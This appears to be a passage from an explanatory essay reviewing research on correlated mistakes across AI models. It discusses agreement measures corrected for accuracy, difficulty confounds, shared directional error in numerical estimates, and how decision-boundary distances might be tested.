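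More capable models seem to share more mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Instead of right-or-wrong agreement, they used the probability that two models choose the same option, corrected for accuracy. This corrected measure rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues likewise found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for shared developers, shared architectures and similar sizes. If the models' disagreements stayed constant while their mistakes became fewer, kappa would fall, as in the example with two boundaries. So either disagreements decline faster than mistakes do, or a growing share of the remaining mistakes are on questions that are flawed or misleading for every model.

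Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much of the correlation comes from difficulty. They used the models' answers to estimate each model's ability and each answer option's difficulty, then looked for correlation beyond what these estimates predicted. In the two multiple-choice datasets that Kim and colleagues had also used, much of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. The results are compatible because Goel and colleagues were explaining why similarity rises with capability, while Jo and colleagues were explaining its overall level.

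The correction for difficulty can also remove too much. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training data, the models did not appear correlated, because every question they all failed counted as difficult. The correlation appeared only as the researchers added other developers' models. Jo and colleagues also prove that any pattern of right and wrong answers is consistent with independent models if each model can have its own probability of success on each question, since those probabilities can be set to 0 or 1 to match the pattern. Agreement data therefore can't separate a shared weakness from a hard question without an assumption about what difficulty is.

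Unlike right-or-wrong data, numerical answers show whether each error is too high or too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for rough estimates. They measured errors in powers of ten and averaged each model's errors on each question. These averages had a correlation of 0.83 between pairs of models, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods less sensitive to extremely large and small answers. The models therefore tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction.

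All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this explained only about 17% of the variation in a typical model's average errors. Removing the 5.5% of questions that an audit flagged changed the average error across models by 5.3%, so wrong answers in the key were not the main cause either. Because the errors had a common direction, averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7% compared with a single answer. The reduction would have been at least 74% if the errors on each question had been equally likely to be too high or too low.

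These studies all compare models' answers to fixed questions. None measures boundary distances, because none changes a question step by step until a model's answer changes. Measuring these distances would be harder for text than for images, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. A language model turns words into lists of numbers that one could change gradually, but each model has its own lists, so two models would not share a line along which to compare their boundaries.

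### Distances and mistakes in the same models

The best test of the explanation would measure the distance between boundaries and the number of shared mistakes for many pairs of models, then check whether pairs with closer boundaries share more mistakes. Hwang and colleagues came close to this by comparing the 2017 distance measure with the gain from combining two networks, which depends partly on how rarely the networks make the same mistakes. They did not find the expected relation, but the distance measurements often failed to converge, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation. A limited search found no closer test, though it could easily have missed one.

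Such a test should start from mistakes as well as from correctly labelled images. For an image that both networks mislabel, one could move in a straight line towards the nearest image of the true class that both label correctly, and record the distance at which each network first gives the correct label. The shorter distance would show how far the image lies on the wrong side of both boundaries, at least along that line. If this distance were usually much longer than the gap between the boundaries, they could move apart a good deal without correcting either network, so their closeness would explain little about why the networks share the mistake. If the distance and the gap were similar, a small shift in one boundary would often correct only one network.
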